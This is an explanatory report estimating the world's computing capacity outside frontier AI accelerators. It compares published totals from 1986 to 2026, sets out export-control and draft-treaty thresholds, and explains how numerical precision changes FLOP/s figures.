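# How Much Computing Power Exists Outside Frontier AI Chips, and How Much of It One State Could Use

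## What is being counted, and why

The world's stock of computing hardware includes every processor that still works. Developers train the most capable AI models almost entirely on a small part of that stock, the AI accelerators that Nvidia, Google and a few other companies design for data centres. The rest consists of server processors, personal computers, gaming graphics cards, consoles, phones, older accelerators and scientific supercomputers.

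The size of that remainder matters because proposals to limit AI development mostly rely on monitoring accelerators, and a limit that covers only accelerators would leave a government free to use its other hardware. Such proposals have become more politically plausible. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that around the end of July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

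### Work and speed

One floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Training an AI model takes some total number of FLOP, while the speed of hardware is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The two abbreviations are easy to confuse. The total FLOP a warehouse of chips can perform depends on both the chips' speed and how long they run.

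Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip for AI in 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1,000 TFLOP/s (one TFLOP is 10^12 operations). Suppose a company runs 100,000 of them for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Chips do not hold their peak speed over a long workload, so suppose also a utilisation of 40%, meaning that they average 40% of the peak:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

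This formula doesn't require H100s. A million chips a tenth as fast give the same product, and so do 50,000 H100s over 200 days. Slower hardware is therefore relevant, although the formula doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a million slow chips to work on one model.

### Accelerators and H100-equivalents

A general processor, or CPU, has a modest number of powerful cores. Each core runs quickly through long sequences of instructions in which the next step often depends on the result of the last. Training a neural network, by contrast, consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a chip can work out each entry of the result without waiting for the others. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, explains that accelerators are far more effective than CPUs at AI work because they do this kind of parallel computation efficiently.

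AI chips get that efficiency from units that only multiply and add matrices, which make up much of the chip, and from stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor that keep those units supplied with data. If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, lists these two features as ways an inspector could tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip. A CPU can do the same arithmetic, but more slowly. Gaming graphics cards fall in between because drawing a scene is also parallel work.

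Accelerators differ in speed, so researchers convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip with half the peak speed of an H100 counts as 0.5 H100e. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so an old chip with no 8-bit mode counts for half as much as it would if both chips were compared at 16 bits. Comparing at 8 bits rather than 16 hardly affects a count of new accelerators, but it can halve a count of old ones.

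The unit also measures only peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory and the connections between chips, where ordinary computers fall furthest behind accelerators.

### Where the line falls

Counting what lies outside frontier accelerators requires a definition of a frontier accelerator. The usual yardstick is total processing performance (TPP), which the US government uses to decide which chips need an export licence. The legal definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

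TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. The H100 performs 989 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its 8-bit mode doubles the speed but halves the bit length, so the TPP stays the same.

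Dean counts a chip as AI-relevant if its TPP is at least 4,000 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 4. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of about 19.4. Dean set the thresholds just below the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021, and describes them as covering any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

Where to draw the line is a judgement, and a small shift moves whole classes of hardware across it. If the line were just above the A100, every working A100 would count towards the stock outside frontier AI chips. Such a class can be large. Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, around US export controls, and IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes Chinese orders for over 1.3 million of them at a time when the controls mostly exempted the chip. Under the 2025 text of the rule, a data-centre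 chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Any data-centre chip that falls below all of these thresholds also fails Dean's test. A strict reading of the 4,000 cut-off therefore leaves out more than a million chips that their buyers wanted for AI.

Gaming cards pose the opposite problem, because the best of them count as AI accelerators by performance alone but are missing from Dean's total. The export rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers do not design or market for data centres. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which predates GPT-5, notes that the strongest gaming cards need a licence for China but qualify for a special exception. Those cards must therefore have a TPP of at least 4,800, which is above Dean's threshold of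 4,000. They also meet the density threshold, since a chip with that TPP would need an area of over 1,200 square millimetres to fall short, and no gaming chip is nearly that large. However, Dean estimates the supply of accelerators largely from the output of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and gaming cards use neither.

IAPS advises the US government to keep the distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, because chip designers could work around any precise technical definition proposed so far. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that a similar problem led the US government to drop an earlier measure of computer speed, which rated systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors as highly as specialised high-end machines. The thresholds also change with policy. The Bureau of Industry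 and Security's January rule (2026), which opened case-by-case review of chip exports to China and Macau, kept TPP as the measure but set the ceiling at 21,000, well above the H100, and added a limit on memory bandwidth.

A workable definition of a frontier accelerator is a chip that passes Dean's test and that its maker designed or marketed for data centres. Everything else is outside that category, including CPUs, phones, consoles, accelerators weaker than the A100, and all gaming cards, however fast. The H20 is also outside because its performance fails the test, which is a little awkward for a chip made for AI work in data centres. Supercomputers have to be split between the two categories, because many combine CPUs with accelerators that pass the test.

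### Why an agreement needs the total

An agreement to limit AI training needs something that inspectors can find. Chips are physical objects that come from very few places, whereas FLOP can't be seen from outside a building and software is easy to copy and hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chips. Drafters of agreements have therefore proposed registering accelerators and checking how they are used, while exempting most other computers.

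How much assurance this gives depends on what the other computers could do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. MIRI argues that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock, and the argument applies to any hardware that can train a model. Inspectors could ignore a country's unregistered machines if, working together for a year, they could deliver only 10^22 FLOP, but if they could deliver 10^26, the government could surrender every accelerator it owned and still train a large model. Most work on verification has focused on AI chips instead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)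 covers only projects that use thousands of these chips for months, though it does call for proof that no state has hidden a large, scattered collection of them. MIRI is also concerned about ordinary machines. It cites research that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, and warns that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. It doubts that anyone could monitor those computers and thinks it would be wrong to do so, which is one reason it also wants to restrict research on better training methods.

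### The threshold in MIRI's draft

The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. The 100-day run in the earlier example would use about 350 times the 10^24 limit. To enforce these limits, states would have to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility open to inspection. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network.

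In the current text, 16 H100s amount to 15,824 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,280 GB of memory. Many summaries give 15,840 TFLOP/s, which comes from earlier wording that rounds each H100 up from 989 to 990 TFLOP/s and still appears in *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It. The 0.1% difference has no practical importance.

The limit on memory is new. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* identified a weakness in the original definition. An evader could spread thousands of chips over many small sites, each below 16 H100e, and train on a different part of the data at each site. The definition already forbade this, but an inspector who found one site would have seen nothing plainly illegal there. Capping memory reduces the number of chips that can sit at an unregistered site. MIRI calculates that the cap nearly doubles the evader's costs and multiplies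 the number of sites by five. These figures are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested scales. The announcement refers to high-bandwidth memory, while the definition uses the term "accelerator memory". Gaming cards have ordinary graphics memory, so whether the cap covers them depends on which wording applies.

The drafters set the threshold at 16 H100s so that an unregistered cluster would be too slow to matter. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24. They cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns, and rates one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. On that ratio, 48 to 160 PCs in one building would reach the threshold. The ratio overstates the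 capacity of most PCs, because only the strongest gaming cards reach a TPP of 4,800, which is less than a third of an H100's, and a laptop without a graphics card has far less.

The definition depends on the size of a cluster, so the hardware it covers differs from the hardware included in the count. The drafters concede that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips. They say any chips capable of training or running AI need monitoring once a cluster of them passes the threshold, and they list "every supercomputer" among the examples. Read literally, this also covers a large hall of server CPUs. The rest of the draft fits that reading poorly, since it calls for monitoring the factories that make AI chips and for states to keep such chips apart from other computers where they can. The definition could plausibly include or exclude a cloud company's CPU halls.

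Home and office computers are a clearer case. A gaming PC is far below the threshold, and the drafters want states to monitor chip sales only above 1 H100e, so inspectors would have no record of most purchases. The owner may keep the PC unregistered as long as nobody combines it with others into a covered cluster or uses it for prohibited training. A government that gathered thousands of these machines in one hall would immediately break the agreement, using hardware that inspectors had never listed.

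## Published estimates of the world total since 1986

Published estimates of the world's total computing capacity range from under 10^19 to 10^24 operations per second. Some of that spread is real growth, since the estimates refer to dates between 2007 and 2026. Most of the rest is because researchers counted different machines and used different units.

The two basic ways to estimate the world total are to multiply the number of devices by the performance of each, or to multiply spending on hardware by performance per dollar. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012) describes both and concludes that the choice usually depends on which statistics exist.

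### The inventory for 1986 to 2007

Hilbert and López (2011) first published the most detailed count in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. For each type of machine, they multiplied the estimated number installed worldwide by the type's hardware speed, then added up the products. They used more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them on computing. López and Hilbert (2012) specify in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate* that the computing totals are maximum installed capacity, as if every machine ran at full speed around the clock.

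Their result for 2007 was 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second on general-purpose computers, meaning machines whose users decide what to compute. Personal computers accounted for 66% of this, games consoles for 25%, mobile phones and handheld organisers for 6%, servers and mainframes for 3%, and supercomputers for 0.3%. The world's PCs had a capacity of about 4 × 10^18 instructions per second, and its servers had about 2 × 10^17.

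Hilbert and López estimate that people used only between 6% and 9% of this installed capacity over the two decades. Servers and supercomputers run for more hours a day than PCs, so their shares of the capacity in use, about 11% and 4%, were higher than their shares of the installed capacity. These figures overstate real use because they count every hour a machine is in use, however lightly its processor is working.

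Hilbert and López also counted application-specific chips, which sit inside other devices and do one kind of job. They included microcontrollers (found in everything from microwaves to cars), signal processors (found in modems and CD players) and graphics processors (GPUs). Adding these to the general-purpose machines gives much larger totals:

- 1986: 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second
- 1993: 2.25 × 10^16
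- 2000: 1.8 × 10^18
- 2007: 1.96 × 10^20

Growth sped up over the period, from about 63% a year before 1993 to about 95% a year after 2000. The general-purpose share fell from 41% to 3%, mainly because GPUs overtook everything else from the mid-1990s. The inventory of application-specific chips is incomplete. Hilbert and López included only three prominent types, because these were enough to show that application-specific chips had more capacity than general-purpose computers and that the gap was widening.

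### Why instructions per second are not FLOP/s

An instruction is one step of a processor's program, such as fetching a number from memory, comparing two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. Many instructions involve no floating-point arithmetic, but on some processors a single instruction can multiply several pairs of numbers at once. A chip's FLOP/s can therefore be well below or well above its instructions per second.

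Hilbert and López measured speed with Dhrystone 1.1, a 1980s benchmark of integer and text-handling work. They chose it because most performance data from the 1980s and 1990s used it. They acknowledge that it can favour some computer designs over others.

The industry rates GPUs in FLOP/s, so Hilbert and López had to convert those ratings into instructions per second. The conversion strongly affects the 2007 total, because application-specific chips make up 97% of it and GPUs are the largest part of them. A rough check suggests that the result is too high if read as FLOP/s. Dividing 1.9 × 10^20 operations per second among the about one billion PCs in use in 2007 gives 190 billion each, which only a good gaming card could have reached at the time. Most PCs had basic graphics built into another chip and were far slower. Consoles and other devices account for some of the difference, but probably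 not most of it.

Hilbert's later updates cover storage and telecommunications, not computing. Anyone who wanted a computing total for a year after 2007 had to extrapolate from the 2007 figure or make a new estimate.

### Naik's extrapolation to 2014

In research notes compiled for MIRI in early 2014, Vipul Naik extrapolated from the 2007 general-purpose figure of 6.4 × 10^18. He used a doubling time of 18 months, which implied growth by a factor of 15 to 50, to between 1 and 3 × 10^20. Application-specific chips made up nearly all of the 2007 total, and their capacity had been doubling faster, every 14 months. If the whole total had kept growing at that pace, it would have reached about 10^22 by early 2014.

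This is the bottom of Naik's range for the world's computers running at full capacity, which he guessed was 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. He guessed that they were actually performing 10^20 to 10^22. The extrapolation does not explain the 10^24 figure. The extra factor of 100 may allow for the difference in units, since Naik noted that he still needed a rule for converting instructions into FLOP/s. He also warned that nobody had independently vetted the notes and that running every machine at full capacity would use a prohibitive amount of energy.

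Elsewhere in the notes, Naik rates a cutting-edge home computer at 1 to 100 billion FLOP/s, which makes even the low end look doubtful. At 100 billion FLOP/s each, it would take 100 billion home computers to reach 10^22 FLOP/s. A good graphics card was faster than that, but few people owned one.

### Could the world have afforded it?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, objected that the world could not have paid for so much hardware. The calculation in AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* takes four steps:

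1. The cheapest hardware in 2015 cost about $3 per GFLOP/s (10^9 FLOP/s).
2. If hardware lasts three years, keeping 1 GFLOP/s in service costs $1 a year.
3. A stock of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s is 10^13 to 10^15 GFLOP/s, so it would cost $10^13 to $10^15 a year.
4. Gross world product was about $8 × 10^13, so hardware would have taken up 13% to 1,300% of it.

Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, compared the value of the world's computing hardware with the world's wealth instead. She first tripled Naik's range to allow for two more years of growth, and found that the hardware would make up 40% to 4,000% of all wealth. She did not think most of it could belong to unusually cheap large projects, because Titan, a supercomputer built from CPUs and GPUs, did not seem cheaper per operation than its components.

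The logic is sound, because somebody must have bought whatever hardware exists, but the weak point is the price AI Impacts used. Nvidia's GTX 980, a gaming card launched in 2014 at $549, has a peak speed of about 4,600 GFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. That is 12 cents per GFLOP/s, a twenty-fifth of AI Impacts' price. At 12 cents and a three-year life, a stock of 10^22 FLOP/s would cost about $400 billion a year, or 0.5% of gross world product, and a stock of 10^24 would cost about 50%. The objection therefore still rules out the top of Naik's range, but not the bottom.

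The bottom of the range is still very unlikely, because people spent the $400 billion a year on laptops, phones and servers rather than gaming cards. Most of the price of those devices went on screens, memory, storage and general processors. AI Impacts' own later estimate is also better evidence than the share of world product. It puts all the world's GPUs and TPUs at about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in early 2023, less than half of Naik's minimum for nine years earlier.

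### AI Impacts' estimate for 2015

AI Impacts replaced Naik's figure with an estimate based on hardware spending. The available figures for the world hardware market varied widely, from revenue of $193 billion in 2009 to a forecast of $1,075 billion in spending for 2015. AI Impacts used a range of $300 billion to $1,500 billion for 2015. At $3 per GFLOP/s, that would buy 1 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Multiplying by three to include hardware from the previous two years gives 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

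AI Impacts then reduced the low end of its range to 7.5 × 10^19, mainly because people had probably bought less hardware in earlier years and had not always bought the cheapest kind. It later raised the low end to 2 × 10^20, because Hilbert and López had estimated that much for 2007 and the world's stock was unlikely to have shrunk since. The final range for the end of 2015 was 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

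This method overstates the total by assuming that all the money went on the cheapest GPUs, but understates it by pricing those GPUs at $3 per GFLOP/s. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. The low end is also based on treating instructions per second in 2007 as if they were FLOP/s.

The estimate implied that the world's computing capacity had grown by at most 25% a year since 2007. Over the previous two decades, general-purpose capacity had grown by 61% a year and application-specific capacity by 86%. AI Impacts was puzzled by the slowdown and suggested that hardware prices had begun to fall more slowly or that people had cut their spending, but it was not sure of either.

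Much of the apparent slowdown probably has a simpler explanation, which is a change of unit. AI Impacts checked the 2007 total using a price of $5 for a billion instructions per second, but for 2015 it used $3 for a billion FLOP/s. Taken together, these prices imply that computing became only 40% cheaper in eight years, and with prices that flat, the stock could hardly have grown. The two prices almost certainly measure different things. AI Impacts has since added a notice that the page is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

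In a comment under the page, a reader estimated the world's capacity in November 2021 at 1.5 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, starting from four billion personal computers at roughly 3 TFLOP/s each. The reader wrote 3 TFLOP/s as 3 × 10^9 instead of 3 × 10^12, which made the PC total a thousand times too small. The corrected PC total is 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is probably too high because the four billion machines include phones and cheap laptops that are much slower than 3 TFLOP/s.

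### Counting graphics chips, 2021 to 2023

More recent estimates have concentrated on GPUs, which provide most of the world's FLOP/s. An informal online estimate from about 2021 uses shipments. It assumes that Nvidia and AMD sold 12 million graphics cards a year for five years, and that each card had the speed of an RTX 2080, about 20 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers:

12 million × 20 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

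This estimate leaves out the graphics processors inside laptops. The same source makes a similar calculation for Arm chips, which run most phones and many small devices. Manufacturers sold about 27 billion of them in 2020. At 10 GFLOP/s each, five years of sales at that rate would come to 1.35 × 10^21 FLOP/s, slightly more than the total for graphics cards. But the 10 GFLOP/s figure is a guess, and it is hard to defend as an average because a large share of these chips are simple microcontrollers, many with no floating-point hardware.

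AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) is more careful. It returns to the spending method but treats each year separately:

capacity = sum over years of (dollars spent on GPUs × FLOP/s per dollar × share still working)

Spending comes from consulting firms' estimates of the GPU market for 2017 to 2022, extended to earlier years with a simple growth curve. FLOP/s per dollar comes from a trend that other researchers fitted to a dataset of GPUs, using 32-bit speeds. To estimate the share still working, AI Impacts assumed that GPUs last six years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The result is 3.95 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

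The low estimate of 1.40 × 10^21 assumes a three-year average life, which one study found for GPUs in data centres, and uses the price trend for machine-learning GPUs. The high estimate of 7.71 × 10^21 assumes that every GPU sold since 2010 still works and uses the trend for the best-value GPUs. Both also change the assumptions about market growth.

AI Impacts had one reliable figure for Google's TPUs, Google's report that its Oklahoma data centre held 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It assumed that all seven of Google's TPU sites had the same number of chips, which gave a total of 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the GPU figure. With TPUs included, its best guess was 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.41 to 7.77 × 10^21.

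The spending data are the weakest input because they come from paywalled market reports, and AI Impacts could not tell exactly what those reports covered. One sample appeared to include the graphics processors built into Apple devices. If the reports covered only stand-alone cards, the total could be much too low.

AI Impacts also added 16-bit TPU speeds to 32-bit GPU speeds because the 16-bit format covers the same range of values as the 32-bit one. That does not make the speeds comparable, since a data-centre GPU usually runs many times faster at 16 bits than at 32. Mixing the two hardly affects the sum, because TPUs are a small share of it, but counting GPUs at their 32-bit speeds greatly understates what the data-centre GPUs could do in AI training.

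In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note that the analysis had not distinguished typical from maximum performance and that its figures were probably maximums. The estimate of 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s is therefore best read as peak throughput. At the 40% utilisation assumed in the earlier H100 example, it would be about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s sustained, though few gaming PCs could sustain even 40% on a shared task.

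### Two recent round numbers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a starting value of 10^28 FLOP a year for the computing power available to run AI systems, with a range of 10^27 to 10^29. The starting value averages about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

That value rests on two earlier estimates. In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, Steinhardt (2023) made a quick ballpark estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 0.01% of the world's computational resources. *GATE* combines this with a training total of 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 to get a world total of 10^29. Treating that as a yearly figure assumes that the 0.01% is a share of a year's computing. If GPT-4 instead used 0.01% of the world's hardware for three months, the yearly total would be four times as large. In the other estimate, Barnett calculates that the world's AI hardware could produce at most 10^22 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^29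 FLOP a year.

The model's builders then cut the total by a factor of ten, because they thought it unlikely that all of this capacity could go to AI. Their figure of 10^28 therefore estimates how much capacity would be available to AI, and quoting it as the world's total stock understates that stock by a factor of about ten.

In May 2026 the economist Brad DeLong guessed in *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs* that the world had about 10^10 TOPS (trillions of operations per second on 8-bit numbers), or 10^22 operations per second. He thought that only about 4% of this, 4 × 10^8 TOPS, was in data centres and other places that use their machines intensively, and that this 4% did perhaps 80% of the real work. He thought the rest was mostly idle, short of battery power or behind security barriers.

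DeLong offers these figures as guesses, and they don't match the better counts. He credits Hilbert and López with a world total of 10^5 TOPS for 2006, but their 2007 figures are about 60 times that for general-purpose computers alone and nearly 2,000 times that for all computing hardware.

His split between data centres and other hardware is further off. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative sales of AI accelerators at more than 15 million H100e. An H100 performs about 2,000 TOPS, so these chips total roughly 3 × 10^10 TOPS. That is three times DeLong's world total and 75 times his figure for intensively used machines. If his guess for everything else is about right, AI accelerators now have around three times the 8-bit capacity of all other hardware combined. His guess is too weak to settle the matter, but the comparison casts doubt on his claim that most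 of the world's computing power is on desks and in pockets.

### How far the estimates really disagree

Differences in scope, unit and date explain much of the disagreement between the estimates. Hilbert and López's two totals for 2007, for example, differ by a factor of 30 because of scope alone.

Estimates can also depend heavily on numerical precision. The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* calculated that the 550,000 H100s Nvidia expected to ship in 2023 would add about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, more than double the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers. On 16-bit numbers, the same chips would add about 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, nearly 40 times as much.

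Published totals also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, or 12-fold in three years. There is no comparable count of ordinary computers, so nobody can update an old total with a single growth rate.

None of these totals directly measures the hardware outside frontier AI chips. Hilbert and López's inventory comes closest in scope, because frontier AI chips did not exist in 2007, but it is almost two decades old and in the wrong unit. AI Impacts' 2023 figure is recent enough to be useful, but it combines gaming cards with data-centre GPUs and leaves out CPUs. The table gives all the results as operations per second.

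| Estimate | Date | Scope | Unit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | General-purpose computers | Instructions | 6.4 × 10^18 |
| Hilbert and López | 2007 | The same, plus three types of application-specific chip | Instructions, with GPUs converted from FLOP | 1.96 × 10^20 |
| Naik | Early 2014 | All computers | FLOP, with no settled conversion | 10^22 to 10^24 |
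| AI Impacts | End of 2015 | All computers | FLOP, precision not stated | 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Informal shipment count | About 2021 | Five years of graphics card sales | 16-bit FLOP | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| AI Impacts | Early 2023 | All GPUs and TPUs | Mostly 32-bit FLOP | 3.98 × 10^21 (1.41 to 7.77 × 10^21) |
| The Chip Letter | 2023 | One year's expected H100 shipments | 64-bit FLOP | 1.4 × 10^19 |
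| *GATE* | Start of 2025 | Capacity available to run AI | FLOP per year, converted | 3 × 10^20 (3 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^21) |
| DeLong | May 2026 | All computers | 8-bit operations | 10^22 |

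## Why the same hardware yields different FLOP/s figures

An H100's specifications list speeds of 34, 67, 495, 989 and 1,979 trillion operations per second. All five figures are correct, because each applies to a different combination of numerical precision and circuits on the chip. They are also peak speeds, which no real workload reaches. To total the world's computing power, a researcher therefore needs a rule for converting between precisions and a discount from peak to sustained throughput.

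### How to calculate a peak speed

Manufacturers usually calculate peak speed from a chip's design. They count the operations it would complete if every arithmetic circuit had new work on every tick of the clock. For a processor:

peak FLOP/s = cores × clock speed × numbers per vector × multiply-add units per core × 2

A vector is a short row of numbers that a core processes with one instruction. As in the TPP formula, each multiply-add counts as two operations.

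Frontier, a US supercomputer, uses AMD server processors with 64 cores running at 2 GHz. Each core has two multiply-add units that work on 256-bit vectors, and a 256-bit vector holds four 64-bit numbers:

64 × 2 × 10^9 × 4 × 2 × 2 ≈ 2.05 × 10^12 FLOP/s

*Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) also rates this processor at 2 TFLOP/s. A vector holds eight 32-bit numbers, so at 32 bits the speed doubles to 4.1 TFLOP/s. It does not double again at 16 bits, because the processor has no 16-bit arithmetic circuits and must convert the numbers to 32 bits first.

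The H100 has two sets of circuits. Nvidia's white paper on the chip lists 16,896 ordinary 32-bit cores and 528 matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. An ordinary core completes one multiply-add per tick, and a matrix unit completes 512 of them on 16-bit numbers:

ordinary cores: 16,896 × 1 × 2 × 1.98 × 10^9 ≈ 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s

matrix units: 528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s

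The two Nvidia clock speeds differ slightly because Nvidia rates the matrix units at a lower speed. Both are boost clocks, the fastest the chip runs, whereas the 2 GHz for Frontier's processor is its base clock. Using the processor's boost clock instead would raise its figure somewhat, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

The table gives the H100's speeds in TFLOP/s.

| Precision | Ordinary cores | Matrix units |
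|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 67 |
| FP32 | 67 | 495 (TF32 format) |
| BF16 | 134 | 989 |
| FP8 | none | 1,979 |

TF32 is a compromise format. The chip stores the numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them using only 19.

Nvidia's data sheet lists twice these speeds for TF32, BF16 and FP8. The doubled figures assume "structured sparsity", where two of every four values in a matrix are zero and the chip can skip them. Developers rarely train models this way. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the doubled figures as a recurring source of confusion. Nvidia's claim that an H100 reaches one petaflop (1,000 TFLOP/s) in "single-precision" matrix work depends on both TF32 and sparsity. True 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip runs at 67 TFLOP/s. The Chip Letter used a sparse figure when it calculated that Nvidia's 2023 H100 shipments had about eight times the capacity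 of the existing public cloud. Without sparsity, the ratio is about four.

### How precision changes the weight of each chip

At 32 bits, one H100 delivers as many FLOP/s as 16 of Frontier's processors. At 16 bits it delivers as many as about 240, because the H100 speeds up fifteenfold and the processor doesn't speed up. A world total at 32 bits therefore gives ordinary processors fifteen times as much weight, relative to H100s, as a total at 16 bits.

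A gaming card can rank above or below an H100 depending on the precision at which both are measured. Nvidia's RTX 4090, its best gaming card of 2022, has a peak of 83 TFLOP/s at 32 bits, which is higher than an H100's. At 16 bits its peak is 165 TFLOP/s, a sixth of an H100's.

The card multiplies 16-bit numbers at 330 TFLOP/s if it keeps its running totals in 16 bits, but at only 165 TFLOP/s if it keeps them in 32. Training usually needs 32-bit totals because rounding errors build up when a chip adds thousands of products. The export rule's measure, TPP, uses the faster speed, which gives the card a TPP of about 5,300, above the 4,800 threshold.

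Some newer processors also have matrix units. Intel has built them into its main server processors since 2023, and they raise a core's peak from 64 operations per tick at 32 bits to 1,024 at 16 bits. An estimate of server processors' total 16-bit computing power therefore depends heavily on how many of them have matrix units.

### Which precisions training uses

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic, but neural networks tolerate coarse rounding. Developers do most training arithmetic at 16 bits, usually in the BF16 format, and increasingly at 8. Some are moving to 4 bits. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes methods for training an eight-billion-parameter model with much of the arithmetic at 4 bits.

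A training run normally mixes precisions. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents software for training language models on gaming cards. In its 8-bit mode, the large matrix multiplications inside the model use FP8, while attention, the output layer and gradient accumulation stay in BF16. Switching a seven-billion-parameter model from BF16 to this mode on an RTX 4090 raised training speed by 59%. The card's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, but the gain was smaller because some of the work stayed at 16 bits and converting numbers between formats took time.

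Adding operations at different precisions produces a number with no clear meaning. A chip can't run at its 64-bit and 8-bit peaks at the same time, so summing the lines of its data sheet counts the same hardware more than once. Adding one chip's 64-bit speed to another's 8-bit speed treats different amounts of work as equal. A simulation that needs 64-bit numbers can't simply replace each operation with an 8-bit one.

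A supercomputer's measured speed and rank depend on the precision the benchmark uses. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest listed supercomputers, uses a benchmark called HPL that solves a huge set of linear equations at 64 bits. A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, does most of the calculation at lower precision and then corrects the answer to the same accuracy. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), China's LineShine leads on HPL with 2.2 EFLOPS, ahead of El Capitan in the United States. On HPL-MxP, El Capitan reaches 16.7 EFLOPS, while LineShine reaches 7.9 and ranks fourth. LineShine consists entirely of processors whose 16-bit peak is four times their 64-bit peak, while El Capitan's accelerators gain much more from lower precision.

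### Three ways to convert

The simplest way to compare chips is to rate them all at one precision. Total Processing Performance (TPP) instead multiplies a chip's speed at each precision by the number of bits and takes the highest result. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents compare chips by their 8-bit speeds where possible.

The table applies these rules to four older or weaker devices, with an H100 counted as 1. The V100 was Nvidia's main data-centre chip from 2017. Frontier's processor has neither an 8-bit nor a 16-bit floating-point mode, so the table uses its 32-bit speed for both.

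| Device | Common precision, 32-bit | Common precision, 16-bit | Bit-weighted | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| V100 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| RTX 4090 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Frontier's processor | 0.061 | 0.0041 | 0.0083 | 0.0021 |

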